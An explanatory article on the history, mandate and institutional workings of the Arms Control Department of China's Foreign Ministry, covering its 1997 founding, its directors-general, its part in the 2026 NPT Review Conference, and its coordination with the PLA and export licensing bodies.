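# China's Foreign Ministry Arms Control Department: history and institutional role

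## What is the Arms Control Department, and what is it responsible for?

The Department of Arms Control (Junkong Si, 军控司) handles arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which set it up in 1997. Its diplomats prepare China's positions on nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons, help negotiate treaties on them, and speak for China at many of the meetings where governments discuss them. Sun Xiaobo, its director-general since at least July 2023, is also the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs.

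Arms control means agreed limits on the kinds, numbers, testing or use of weapons. Countries can practice it and still keep very large arsenals. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia but left each with far more warheads than any other state. Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons. Non-proliferation means preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of missiles, to more states or groups. *核兵器のない世界をめざして*, a public leaflet from Japan's Foreign Ministry, also includes in its definition of non-proliferation the materials and technology that could help someone build such weapons. Export control, the state licensing of sensitive sales abroad, therefore usually accompanies non-proliferation.

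### Where the department sits

Chinese ministries divide their work among departments (si), each under a director-general. Some of the Foreign Ministry's departments cover a region. The ministry says one of these handles bilateral relations with the countries in its area, makes representations to their governments and guides the embassies there. The Department of Arms Control instead covers one class of issues, which it handles with any country.

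Authority over the Arms Control Department begins in the Communist Party. The Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, decides the general principles and priorities of foreign policy. In *Statement for the Record*, evidence for a US congressional commission, the political scientist Jean-Pierre Cabestan (2022) wrote that the Party commission may endorse decisions that ministries have prepared. Its office is small (he guessed 100 to 200 people), so it relies on the ministries for staff, expertise and daily management. Wu (2021), in *Emergence of the Central Office of Foreign Affairs*, put more emphasis on the Foreign Ministry's subordination, writing that it operates under the Party commission's office and that the foreign minister is not the country's chief diplomat.

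The second half of that description is out of date. Wang Yi was promoted from foreign minister to head of the commission's office in 2022, and became foreign minister again in 2023 after Qin Gang lost the post within seven months, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Foreign Affairs Apparatus Grapples With Succession Challenges*. Wang was still foreign minister on December 3, 2026, when he met Luxembourg's deputy prime minister, and CGTN's *China's top diplomat holds talks with deputy PM of Luxembourg* (2026) also used the senior title, "top diplomat," in its headline.

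The Foreign Ministry is one of the ministries of the State Council, China's cabinet (NPC Observer, *State Council Organizational Chart*, 2023). Under the 1982 text of the State Council's organic law, the minister has overall responsibility for the ministry and works with two to four vice ministers (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China*, English translation). Cabestan places assistant ministers just below the vice ministers. These senior officials divide responsibility for the departments among themselves. For instance, when Ma Zhaoxu became a vice minister in 2019, he took charge of international organizations and conferences, international economic affairs and arms control (Wang, *Veteran diplomat appointed vice-foreign minister*, 2019).

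Liu Bin, an assistant minister, now seems to oversee arms control. On March 24, 2026, he opened a symposium in Beijing on arms control diplomacy, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the International Symposium* (2026). The same day, he met Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026). An official supervising the department would do both, though neither event proves that he has that role.

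The director-general is next in line. The Foreign Ministry's web page for the department, as it stood on November 25, 2026, lists Sun as director-general and Wang Daxue as the only deputy. An earlier version, with entries up to May 2025, also listed a second deputy, Li Chijiang, ahead of Wang. Li left because Xi appointed him ambassador for disarmament affairs in Geneva in August 2026, replacing Shen Jian, as the ministry announced in *President Xi Jinping Appoints New Ambassadors* (2026). Shen had also been a deputy director-general of the department before going to Geneva, according to *Ambassador SHEN Jian*, a profile by UNITAR, the UN's training institute.

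The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which owns the weapons under discussion, is outside this chain. It answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, so the department has to consult the PLA but cannot give it orders.

### The official mandate

China's Foreign Ministry describes the department's functions in four sentences in *The Department of Arms Control*. They have hardly changed since at least April 2024, the date of an older copy.

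The department's first duty is to report on "arms control, disarmament, nonproliferation, export control and global and regional security". Reporting is how an office in the Chinese system gets its views to decision-makers. The analyst Yun Sun (2022) told the same US commission that the policy process begins with reports and other inputs from the agencies. If the department writes the first report on a proposed test ban, for example, it has a chance to frame the question for its superiors. The mandate doesn't show how often they follow its advice.

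Export control is the most technical subject on that list. The department maintains a catalog of about 35 Chinese laws and regulations on the subject, the Foreign Ministry's *中国防扩散和出口管制法律法规* (2024). They run from the 1987 regulations on nuclear materials to the Export Control Law of 2020, and include rules for missile parts, germ cultures, industrial chemicals and veterinary medicines. Many cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A fermenter, for example, can make vaccine or anthrax, so a government that has promised not to spread biological weapons needs a way to check who is buying one. The department's mandate does not, however, give it the power to issue or refuse a license.

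Its second duty is to organize the development of policy. "Organize" seems accurate because the department is in the middle of a hierarchy. It can collect views and produce a draft, but it needs approval from above. The Foreign Ministry's *Activities*, a list of the department's recent business, includes two published results from November 2025, a white paper on arms control and a position paper on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons ban.

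The department also manages "related cases" with "other departments". The ministry does not define a case, but in this field it would normally be something like a suspicious shipment, or a company that a foreign government accuses of selling missile technology. "Other departments" probably includes bodies outside the Foreign Ministry, since official Chinese usage also applies the word to ministries of the State Council.

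The department also organizes negotiations on treaties and agreements. This includes bargaining over the text and holding quieter related talks, such as China's consultations on arms control and non-proliferation with France in 2025 and Pakistan in 2023. Even when the two sides aren't seeking a treaty, such talks let them explain their policies, test each other's reactions and look for support before a larger meeting.

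The department's mandate is to work with others to ensure that China complies with the treaties it has joined. Much of this is paperwork. For example, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must account for their chemical industries' activities, and in May 2023 the department posted a report on how China implements the convention. In November 2025 it listed a workshop in Guangzhou where Southeast Asian countries discussed implementing the ban on biological weapons.

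The department also guides China's missions abroad on these subjects. Ambassadors at disarmament meetings speak for the government and receive guidance from Beijing on what to say. The most important of these missions is in Geneva, where the ambassador for disarmament affairs works.

The English text of the mandate does not mention artificial intelligence or cyber affairs, though they are now a good part of what the department's officials do. In November 2026, three of the ten latest documents listed under the mandate concerned one or the other: a speech by Sun on AI and human development, the chair's statement from a July conference on AI governance, and remarks by Wang Lei, the ministry's coordinator for cyber and digital affairs. Three of the seven latest entries in the list of activities were about cyberattacks or cybersecurity. The mandate's phrase "global and regional security" is broad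 enough to cover such work, so the department is not necessarily exceeding its mandate.

### The forums

Most of the department's public work takes place in a few international bodies with different powers. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which China joined in 1980, is the standing multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. It works by consensus, so any member can stop a negotiation from starting. The director-general sometimes attends its annual high-level session. Sun spoke there in February 2025, as the ministry reported in *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2025). A year later, the resident ambassador, Shen, gave China's speech (*Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, 2026).

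The First Committee of the UN General Assembly meets in New York each autumn to discuss disarmament and international security. All UN members belong to it. It can vote on resolutions and send them to the full Assembly, but they do not bind governments as a treaty would. Sun led the Chinese delegation in October 2026 and accused the United States in the general debate of an obsession with "absolute strategic advantages", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026).

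A third forum, also in Geneva, is for members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Members also discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator.

China joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1992. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five undertake to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Roughly every five years, the members hold a review conference to examine how well they have all kept these commitments and try to agree on a final document.

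### A worked example: the 2026 NPT Review Conference

The eleventh such conference met in New York from April 27 to May 22, 2026, with the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet presiding. China had started preparing years earlier. At the three preparatory sessions, it submitted papers on subjects including nuclear risks, no-first-use of nuclear weapons and the AUKUS plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Shortly before the conference opened, it submitted a national report on how it was implementing the treaty (CGTN, *China adheres to Treaty of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

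The department's page has six documents from the conference itself, including four speeches and two working papers, which are governments' written proposals to the other delegations. The longer paper, China's Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), consists largely of 25 passages proposed for the conference's closing text. Nine concern disarmament, eleven non-proliferation and five the peaceful use of nuclear energy. China wanted the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to cut theirs first, and the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate a treaty on mutual no-first-use, in which each would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another. It also asked the conference to express concern over US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection.

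In the shorter paper, *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry attacked only Japan. It cited Japan's stock of 44.4 tons of separated plutonium, about 8.6 tons of it held in Japan, and remarks by Japanese officials about revising the country's ban on nuclear weapons. It made six requests, including more frequent inspections of Japan and caution by other states in nuclear cooperation with it. The plutonium figures come from a Japanese government report, but the conclusion that Japan is "only inches away" from nuclear weapons is China's own. Even if Japan could build a bomb, that would not mean it had decided to.

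Sun himself spoke in the general debate on April 29, where each delegation presents its whole policy. His *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (2026) covered preventing nuclear war, disarmament, regional disputes, Japan and nuclear energy. He restated China's no-first-use policy and rejected a proposed multilateral dialogue on nuclear arms control, saying China had "no interest" and calling the proposal an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others. He also listed recent Chinese steps to reassure other countries, such as showing representatives of non-nuclear states around a decommissioned nuclear facility and giving some countries advance notice of missile tests.

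After the general debate the conference split into three main committees, and other Chinese diplomats took over. On May 1 an unnamed member of the Chinese delegation addressed the committee on disarmament. In the version the ministry posted, *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), the delegation defended China's reluctance to disclose details of its arsenal more fully, arguing that transparency should be voluntary because nuclear forces and security conditions differ from state to state.

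Shen, then still ambassador in Geneva, spoke in the other two committees. On May 4 he spoke on non-proliferation, objecting to AUKUS and to the stationing of US nuclear weapons in allied countries (*Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). Jiji Press reported that a Japanese representative rebutted China's charges at the same session (*China Raps Japan Again at NPT Review Conference*, 2026). The next day Shen spoke on nuclear energy. He opposed using export controls for political ends and promoted a resolution on peaceful uses that China planned to bring back to the General Assembly that year. Sun had announced the same resolution in his speech.

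None of the six documents names its drafters, but the wording suggests that they came from a common text. Sun and Shen both spoke of an imbalance "between Japan's production and consumption of sensitive nuclear materials", and both wanted the world to "remain highly vigilant". The department is the most likely origin of that text because it organizes policy and guides missions, and the ministry files all six documents under it. Other ministries or the military may well have supplied or changed parts of the text.

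The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. It broke down over Iran. Diplomats told Arms Control Today, for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. China had asked for criticism of the US strikes in the eleventh of its 25 passages. Because there was no final document, none of the 25 became part of an agreed text.

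## Why was it created in 1997, and how has its work grown since?

The Foreign Ministry dealt with arms control for 17 years before it had a department for it. When China joined the Conference on Disarmament in 1980, most of its representatives came from the ministry's Department of International Organizations, according to *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control* (Hsu, 1999). Hsu, an analyst at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, relied mainly on official Chinese press reports and private conversations with Chinese contacts.

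That arrangement suited a country with few commitments. China had joined treaties on matters such as Antarctica and outer space, but Gill and Medeiros pointed out in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000) that these put no real limit on its nuclear forces. In the mid-1980s, US plans for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, pushed China to develop a fuller position. According to Hsu, Chinese leaders feared that an arms race would hold back economic development and that the shield would weaken their small arsenal as a deterrent. Several Chinese organizations began to study arms control as a result. Sha Zukang, who later became the department's first head, moved into disarmament work at about the same time.

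### The workload of the 1990s

China joined the NPT in 1992 and signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and the CTBT in 1996. Each treaty created ongoing work.

Negotiations on the CTBT, which bans all nuclear test explosions, ran from January 1994 to August 1996. Gill and Medeiros called it the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its weapons capabilities. Much of the bargaining was technical, including over what should happen when one country suspected another of a secret test. The United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's executive council voted to stop it, while China wanted the council to approve each one first. According to *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001), they settled on approval by 30 council members, using a Chinese compromise formula.

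The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, required the country to make regular declarations and admit foreign inspectors. China had also promised in 1993 to report its nuclear imports and exports to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it sent the UN yearly figures on its trade in conventional arms.

Meanwhile, the United States was pressing China to stop selling missiles and nuclear technology, especially to Iran and Pakistan. In 1991 alone, it sent six senior officials to discuss missile exports. It imposed sanctions over missile technology in 1991 and 1993, and over chemical exports to Iran in 1997. Medeiros wrote that China often denied a sale at first, and sometimes admitted it later or changed its policy.

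### Four divisions

The ministry set up the department in autumn 1997. Sha, who took charge, had been disarmament ambassador in Geneva since 1995 and China's chief negotiator on the CTBT. One of his deputies, He Yafei, had been a counsellor in the international organizations department, according to the United Nations Office at Geneva's *Presentation of Credentials* (2010).

Gill and Medeiros described four divisions, as they stood in the department's first years:

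- The first division covered nuclear testing, nuclear non-proliferation, fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs) and nuclear export controls.
- The second covered chemical and biological weapons, including compliance with the chemical weapons ban and controls on chemical exports.
- The third covered conventional weapons and missiles. Its subjects included landmines, the UN arms trade register and the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports. China was not a member but had promised to follow the group's original guidelines.
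- The fourth, or "comprehensive", division mainly did research for the rest of the department. It had also handled security issues in Southeast Asia.

The department then expanded while the Foreign Ministry and the wider government were shrinking. The restructuring of March 1998 abolished entire government bodies, including the Ministry of Chemical Industry. Gill and Medeiros took the department's growth during these cuts as a sign of Beijing's rising interest in arms control. Their reading seems reasonable, though they gave no head count.

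### Why a separate department?

The reasons have to be inferred from the timing and the department's early duties, both of which fit a treaty workload. The largest negotiation, over the CTBT, had ended a year earlier, but the chemical weapons ban entered into force in April 1997, so declarations and inspections were just beginning. More talks also seemed likely. Sha recalled in Heilmann (2016), *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, that the five nuclear powers had agreed to go straight from the CTBT to a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, though there is still no such treaty. Gill and Medeiros found the new department most active on internationally negotiated treaties and regimes.

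The timing fits American pressure even more closely. In September 1997 China's foreign minister reportedly promised the United States in private that China would stop selling two types of anti-ship missile to Iran. On October 16 China joined the Zangger Committee, which coordinates nuclear export controls. Later that month, at a summit in the United States, it promised in writing not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. Export controls are also among the duties of three of the department's four divisions. But the American demands that Gill and Medeiros described were about what China sold, not how its ministry was organized. They also thought the department had a smaller role in export controls than in treaties, and I would expect the reverse if it had been created mainly to satisfy Washington.

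Concern for China's image explains its participation in the treaties better than it explains the creation of the department. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese nuclear test in May 1995, and after France's last test in January 1996 China was the only country still testing. When China stopped that July, it said it was partly responding to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros believed that concern for image helped overcome serious misgivings inside China about the CTBT. This concern therefore probably created much of the arms control work, but the old department could in principle have kept doing it.

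The ministry's need for its own expertise helps explain why it created a separate department. Hsu thought that only specialists in China's nuclear weapons and nuclear power organizations had a solid grasp of both the strategic and technical sides of arms control. Diplomats who moved on to unrelated UN business every few years would have found it hard to keep up with them. Sha, the department's founder, was still making a version of this argument in 2021, when he told an arms control meeting in Beijing that China needed a professional team. Pekingnology published the speech as *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*. Because Sha gave it 24 years later, the speech is only indirect evidence of why the ministry acted in 1997.

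On balance, the workload seems the main reason, and the need for specialists the best explanation for why the ministry chose a full department.

### The directors-general

The department produced specialists. Wang Qun had joined it by 1998, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Mr. WANG Qun* (2000). He later became disarmament ambassador in Geneva and returned to run the department in 2014. Cheng Jingye was a deputy director of the department from 2000 to 2003, served in New York and Geneva, and returned as director-general in 2007.

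| Director-general | Known dates | Other posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sha Zukang | 1997–2001 | Disarmament ambassador in Geneva before; head of the Geneva mission after |
| Liu Jieyi | Between 2001 and 2007 | UN ambassador in New York from 2013 |
| Cheng Jingye | 2007–2011 | Deputy head of the Geneva mission before; UN ambassador in Vienna after |
| Pang Sen | In office in September 2013 | Led the delegation to that year's CTBT conference |
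| Wang Qun | 2014–2018 | Disarmament ambassador in Geneva earlier; UN ambassador in Vienna after |
| Fu Cong | 2018–2022 | Deputy head of the Geneva mission before; later ambassador to the EU and the UN |
| Sun Xiaobo | Since July 2023 or earlier | Also coordinator for AI affairs |

The dates for Cheng and Wang come from two notices by the UN Information Service in Vienna, both titled *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials* (2011 and 2018). Fu's dates come from a United Nations publication of the same title.

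The record of who led the department has gaps. China Daily's *China's new UN envoy takes seat amid Syrian turmoil* (2013) lists Liu's time as director-general without dates. He had left by 2007, when he became an assistant minister, and others may also have held the post between Sha and Cheng. Pang appears as director-general in his *Statement by Mr. Pang Sen, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (2013), but it's unclear when he started. It's also unclear who was in charge between Fu's departure in 2022 and Sun's first known appearance as director-general.

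The department's English name changed gradually. The ministry still called it the Department of Arms Control and Disarmament in 2013, but was using "Department of Arms Control" by November 2017. Other organizations used both names. The Vienna notice for Cheng used the short name in 2011, and the notice for Wang used the long name in 2018. The Chinese name, Junkong Si, refers only to arms control, so this looks like a change of translation rather than a retreat from disarmament.

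### Missile defense, exports and outer space

Missile defense, the issue that had first drawn China into arms control studies, became a concern again soon after the department opened. By 2001, Medeiros considered American missile defense plans the central security dispute between China and the United States. China was especially worried that the United States would supply Taiwan with such a system, and it implicitly linked its restraint on missile exports to the issue.

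China agreed in November 2000 to issue export rules modeled on those of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and published them in 2002. In December 2003 the government published its first white paper on non-proliferation, which explained its policy and the new export control system to foreign readers.

This work extended naturally to outer space, since a missile shield can use satellites to track missiles and might one day include interceptors in orbit. In January 2008 Cheng held talks in Beijing with his Russian counterpart, Anatoly Antonov. They discussed missile defense, an arms race in space, nuclear disarmament and export control, according to the Foreign Ministry's *China And Russia Hold Arms Control And Non-proliferation Consultation* (2008). That year the two countries submitted a draft treaty against placing weapons in space to the Conference on Disarmament. They revised it in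 2014, but it has not become a treaty.

### Cyber diplomacy

Cyber affairs are further from the work of the original four divisions. The department probably came to them through the UN, where the First Committee treats governments' conduct in cyberspace as an international security issue. China, Russia and others proposed a code of conduct for information security to the General Assembly in 2011, and Chinese experts joined the UN groups that discussed rules for states.

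Fu was the ministry's cyber affairs coordinator in 2013 and 2014, though his biography does not show whether that job was then part of the department. The department's link to cyber affairs is clearer from November 2017, when Wang Qun discussed cybersecurity, outer space, the NPT, Iran and North Korea with Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statements and Documents* shows that by October 2019 the department was posting speeches by Wang Lei, the next known coordinator, among its own documents.

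China's main position is that each state has the right to control the networks and data on its territory. It is wary of applying the existing law of armed conflict to cyberspace and prefers to negotiate new agreements. It holds regular cyber dialogues with Russia, France, Germany, the EU and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

### Talks with the United States

In May 1998, during the department's first year, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. In unusually close cooperation, the United States and China then began drafting Security Council Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests and called on India and Pakistan to give up their nuclear programs. Sha later claimed to have helped draft it.

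NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. The United States called the bombing an accident, but China canceled nearly all non-proliferation talks between the two countries until July 2000. Officials from both countries still met in Beijing to prepare for the 2000 NPT review conference, which produced an agreed final document.

Contacts continued at several levels. In December 2009 Cheng led the Chinese side at an unofficial conference of 40 officials and experts in Beijing (Lieggi, 2010, *7th US-China Conference on Arms Control, Disarmament and Nonproliferation*). In January 2018 Wang Qun met Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, to discuss Iran, North Korea and non-proliferation.

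On November 6, 2023, Sun met in Washington with Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, for the first talks of their kind in almost five years. No second round followed, and in July 2024 the Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended discussions about one because of American arms sales to Taiwan. As in 1999, the immediate cause was a dispute outside the arms control talks. The department can prepare and lead such talks, but they depend on the wider relationship with Washington.

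### The white papers of 1995 and 2025

Two government white papers, published 30 years apart, roughly show how much the agenda has widened. The first, by China's State Council Information Office (1995), appeared two years before the department was created. It was largely about China's own restraint, with separate chapters on troop cuts, low defense spending and the conversion of arms factories to civilian production. The government reported that it had reduced the PLA from 4.238 million people to 3.199 million by 1990, and that civilian goods made up about 80 percent of the defense industry's output in 1994, up from 8 percent in 1979. The paper mentioned space weapons mainly in passing.

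*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 paper by China's State Council Information Office, has sections on missile defense, outer space, cybersecurity and military uses of AI, as well as the older subjects, but no chapter on troop cuts. It also shows how much routine work the treaties now require. Medeiros counted "over a dozen" chemical weapons inspections in China by about 2000. By the end of 2024 there had been 701, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. China also reported regular arms control consultations with more than 20 countries and international organizations.

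The political scientist Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, compared both papers with a third from 2005, which had already added sections on missiles and an arms race in space. She also found a change of tone. The 1995 paper was cautiously optimistic about the world after the Cold War, while the 2025 paper blames much of a deepening crisis on "a certain country", clearly the United States. In 1995 China presented itself mainly as a force for peace that had limited its own military, but by 2025 it wanted to shape the rules for everyone.

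White papers are publicity, so they are better evidence of what China wants to discuss than of what it will accept. Both papers include the no-first-use promise. But the 2025 paper avoids addressing foreign demands for more openness about China's growing nuclear arsenal, and Mokry expects Beijing to resist any agreement that would cap the arsenal.

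## How does it work with the military, other ministries and the Geneva mission?

The department needs the agreement of organizations it cannot command, such as the PLA, the nuclear weapons laboratories and the Commerce Ministry. Drawing on interviews with Chinese arms control diplomats, Medeiros wrote in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002) that the ministry replaced its 15-person disarmament division with a department of about 40 partly because negotiations inside China, as well as abroad, required someone with the rank of director-general.

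In the 1990s the ministry often began by inviting 30 to 40 experts from across the government to a "preliminary meeting" (wuxu hui) to discuss how to respond to a new development, such as a change in American policy. COSTIND, the commission that then ran the defense industries, had a smaller group of 10 to 20 senior experts who met every month or two. The best-documented disagreements and joint work among these people date from 1994 to 2005. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with Chinese officials.

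### The test ban, 1994 to 1996

The PLA and the nuclear weapons scientists argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign the CTBT, though they did not oppose the treaty outright. The other nuclear powers had tested far more, and the United States was spending heavily on ways to keep its warheads reliable without testing. The scientists feared that China might lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack if the United States also built effective missile defenses.

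The Foreign Ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake. According to Gill and Medeiros, who interviewed officials in Beijing in 1997, it also said that signing would show good faith under the NPT, encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further, and help China's economy by keeping its surroundings peaceful. Sha was especially active in making this case to military leaders.

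Institutional affiliation did not reliably predict views on a test ban. Zou Yunhua, a PLA officer who served with the Chinese delegation in Geneva, wrote in January 1994 that a ban was "an inevitable development". Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said two years later that China would not sign one unconditionally.

The leadership sided with the ministry but gave the weapons scientists time for more tests. China carried out six tests from June 1994 to July 1996, more than double its average rate since 1964. Meanwhile, its negotiators held out for weaker inspections and an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Gill and Medeiros thought these demands probably helped to stall the talks while testing continued. In early June 1996, China announced that it would stop after one more test, and it soon dropped its main objections to the treaty.

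The ministry's victory may have been smaller than it looks. Chinese leaders had said from the start of the negotiations that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996, which suggests that they had decided in principle by 1993 or earlier to sign. If so, the later argument was mostly about timing and terms.

China's warhead program may also have been advanced enough to continue without more tests. In 1999 a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The Chinese government replied that it had mastered the neutron bomb and the miniaturization of warheads by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. Either account would mean that China had less need to keep testing.

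Even so, the military had recommended further tests, and Hsu reported that many Chinese arms control experts saw "tremendous risks" in signing because it locked China into a technically inferior position. The diplomats seem to have won a real argument, and signing apparently put China at less of a disadvantage than the weapons scientists had claimed.

The dispute also made coordination more regular. The ministry, the PLA and the weapons laboratories consulted each other formally for more than two years. Scientists from the institute that designs China's warheads gave the delegation technical support. A PLA expert told Medeiros that the Second Artillery, the secretive force in charge of China's nuclear missiles, took part in discussions between agencies for the first time.

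### The NPT extension, 1995

In spring 1995 NPT members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. Sha told Heilmann in 2016 that he had worked with American diplomats for almost three years to secure an indefinite extension, and had assumed that China would support one. Just before the conference, he said, Beijing switched to supporting a 25-year extension without his knowledge. He led the delegation in practice, since its formal head, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen, attended for only one day.

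Supporters of the 25-year limit made the serious argument that an indefinite extension might allow the five recognized nuclear powers to keep their weapons forever. Sha says he replied that many of the countries sponsoring an indefinite extension were developing countries friendly to China, and that opposing them would be politically wrong. He also warned that other states might use the 25 years to prepare nuclear weapons. Finally, he pointed out that an extension required only a simple majority and almost 100 of the treaty's 178 members were already sponsors, so China would be opposing a decision that was practically made. By his account, Beijing reversed its position after he arrived in New York.

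This is one participant's memory, 21 years later, of an episode in which he is the hero. He wrongly dated China's accession to the NPT to 1993 instead of 1992, and its entry into the International Atomic Energy Agency to 1980 instead of 1984. He also said he did not know about the switch because he had been abroad as an ambassador, apparently for almost three years, but he became disarmament ambassador only in 1995.

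The switch is plausible, since an ambassador gains little by admitting that his own government had not kept him informed. His role in reversing it needs confirmation from another source. He also did not name the people in Beijing who wanted 25 years, so there is no basis for treating this as another dispute between the diplomats and the PLA.

### Instructions from Beijing, and news from Geneva

If Sha's account is broadly right, a senior negotiator could argue with an instruction from Beijing but not ignore it. The department, which did not yet exist in 1995, now has the formal task of guiding China's missions on arms control.

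In the early 1980s the Foreign Ministry set up small groups on arms control at its UN missions in Geneva and New York. They followed the debates and sent working papers home for specialists to review. In 1983 the ministry created the post of ambassador for disarmament affairs so that China's representative would have the same standing as other countries'. The first ambassador, Qian Jiadong, had no experience of arms control, but he had been a secretary to Premier Zhou Enlai, and senior political and military leaders trusted him.

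Later ambassadors were specialists, and many officials moved back and forth between Beijing and Geneva. Four of the department's known directors-general had first worked at the Geneva mission, and the two most recent disarmament ambassadors had been deputy directors-general in Beijing. Officials who draft instructions for Geneva have therefore often carried out such instructions there themselves. This probably makes the instructions more practical and makes it easier for an ambassador to call Beijing and ask for a change.

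Around 1982 the PLA's General Staff began sending officers from its Second Department, which handles military intelligence, to join China's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament. They went at first to learn the subject, but they also monitored the negotiations and wrote analyses for senior officers. Medeiros used the public delegation lists to count more than 20 such officers by about 2002. Analysts from COSTIND's information center also took turns in Geneva and appeared on the lists as Defense Ministry staff.

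The military therefore did not have to rely on diplomats to learn about the talks. The shared postings also helped people from separate bureaucracies get to know each other. One retired diplomat recalled that he first met the PLA and COSTIND officials who worked on arms control on his first trip to the Conference.

### The military's own arms control offices

Until 1998 the military's arms control expertise was spread across several organizations. COSTIND, which answered to both the civilian government and the military, had an arms control office under General Qian Shaojun, a nuclear engineer who had commanded the Lop Nur test site. His office coordinated research at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The General Staff had intelligence analysts and, from 1991, the "703" group, which coordinated the PLA's policies on arms sales and on chemical and biological weapons. The National Defense University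 and the Academy of Military Sciences also had researchers.

The 1998 restructuring moved much of this into a new General Armaments Department, including Qian's office, COSTIND's information center and, according to Hsu, the 703 group. COSTIND became a civilian commission. Hsu expected the change to help the military present a unified position on arms control, but the General Staff kept a role, and its officers continued to help write China's defense white papers.

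The first of those defense papers, published in July 1998, is a rare case where the division of labor is fairly clear. Foreign Ministry officials told Gill and Medeiros in 1998 and 1999 that six or seven experts from the General Staff, the Academy of Military Sciences, the new arms control department and the State Council's information office had compiled it. The PLA members led the work, prepared the first outline and coordinated all the meetings.

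Diplomats seem to have had more influence over whether and when to publish. Foreign governments had received the 1995 arms control paper better than many Chinese officials expected, and many diplomats then called for a fuller one. A Foreign Ministry official said the idea came from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific that was encouraging its members to publish defense papers. The drafters worked to a schedule that let China release the paper at the forum's meeting in Manila that July. The paper contained little new information, as one would expect, because the organization that held the secrets also drafted it.

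The military side of this arrangement changed in January 2016, when Xi abolished the PLA's four general departments and replaced them with 15 smaller bodies directly under the Central Military Commission. A Joint Staff Department took over much of the General Staff's work, and an Equipment Development Department succeeded the General Armaments Department. A few days before that reorganization, the Second Artillery had become the Rocket Force, a full service of the PLA. An Office for International Military Cooperation manages the PLA's foreign contacts.

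The arms control specialists most likely moved with their parent organizations, but this is a guess based on the reform's general outline. If so, the department's likely counterparts would include at least three military bodies besides the Rocket Force.

### Export licensing

The Foreign Ministry used to have little influence over arms sales. When China sold Saudi Arabia about 35 medium-range missiles in 1988, the ministry either opposed the deal or tried to modify it, depending on the account, but did not succeed. Officials at Polytechnologies, an arms exporter then under the General Staff, reportedly answered the ministry's complaints by saying that their main task was to raise money for China's modernization and that it was "wrong to sacrifice the number one mission for the sake of foreign affairs".

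*Chasing the Dragon* (Medeiros, 2005), a study for the American research organization RAND, describes the formal export licensing system China had by 2005. The study draws on Chinese regulations and interviews with officials. The Commerce Ministry led the system and handled most dual-use goods, but other bodies were in charge of some of the most sensitive exports.

| Export, as of 2005 | Lead body | Foreign Ministry's part |
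| --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-use nuclear and missile goods | Commerce Ministry | Gave an opinion when foreign policy was involved |
| Nuclear materials and reactor equipment | China Atomic Energy Agency | Advised on buyers |
| Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention | The office that implements the convention | Consulted on some applications |
| Conventional arms and complete missiles | COSTIND | Gave an opinion when foreign policy was involved |

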